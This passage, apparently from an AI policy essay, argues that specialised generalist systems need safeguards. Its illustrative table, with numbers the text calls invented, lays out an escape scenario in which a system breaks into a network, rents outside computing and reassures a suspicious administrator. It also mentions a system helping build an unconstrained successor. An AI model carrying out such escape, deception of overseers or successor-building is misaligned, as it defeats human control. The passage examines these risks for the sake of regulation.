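The ordinary abilities matter because a harmful plan usually needs several skills. Suppose that a system trying to escape control must break into a network, rent computers elsewhere and reassure a suspicious administrator. If success at each step is independent, its chance of completing the plan is the product of the three probabilities:

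| System | Breaking in | Renting computers | Reassuring the administrator | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow hacking program | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Specialised generalist | 99% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Superhuman at all three | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why we can't assume that adding general competence to a specialist is harmless. The hacking program breaks in as well as the other two but can't use the access it gains. Average ability at the remaining steps is enough to make the specialised generalist dangerous. Current models also have far more general ability than the 2024 definition requires.

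The domain in which a system is superhuman matters just as much. Superhuman skill at predicting crystal structures would do little to help a system resist control if it were ordinary at everything else. Bengio and colleagues identify deception, persuasion, programming, hacking and AI research as the dangerous skills. A specialised generalist that is superhuman at one of these needs the same safeguards as a general system, even if it is unremarkable at medicine and law. AI research is especially problematic because a system that excels at it could help build a successor without the original limits.

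Zhang and colleagues' claim about clear boundaries is most plausible for a system that is expert in one harmless field and used only for work in that field. It becomes less plausible at each of their later stages, as the number of expert fields grows. They present specialised generalists as a faster route to AGI, so their plan includes no stopping point. A regulator who approved expert ability one field at a time could therefore end up approving AGI. Limiting the number of fields would prevent this, but would require an agreed list of fields and a way to test whether a system is expert in each.
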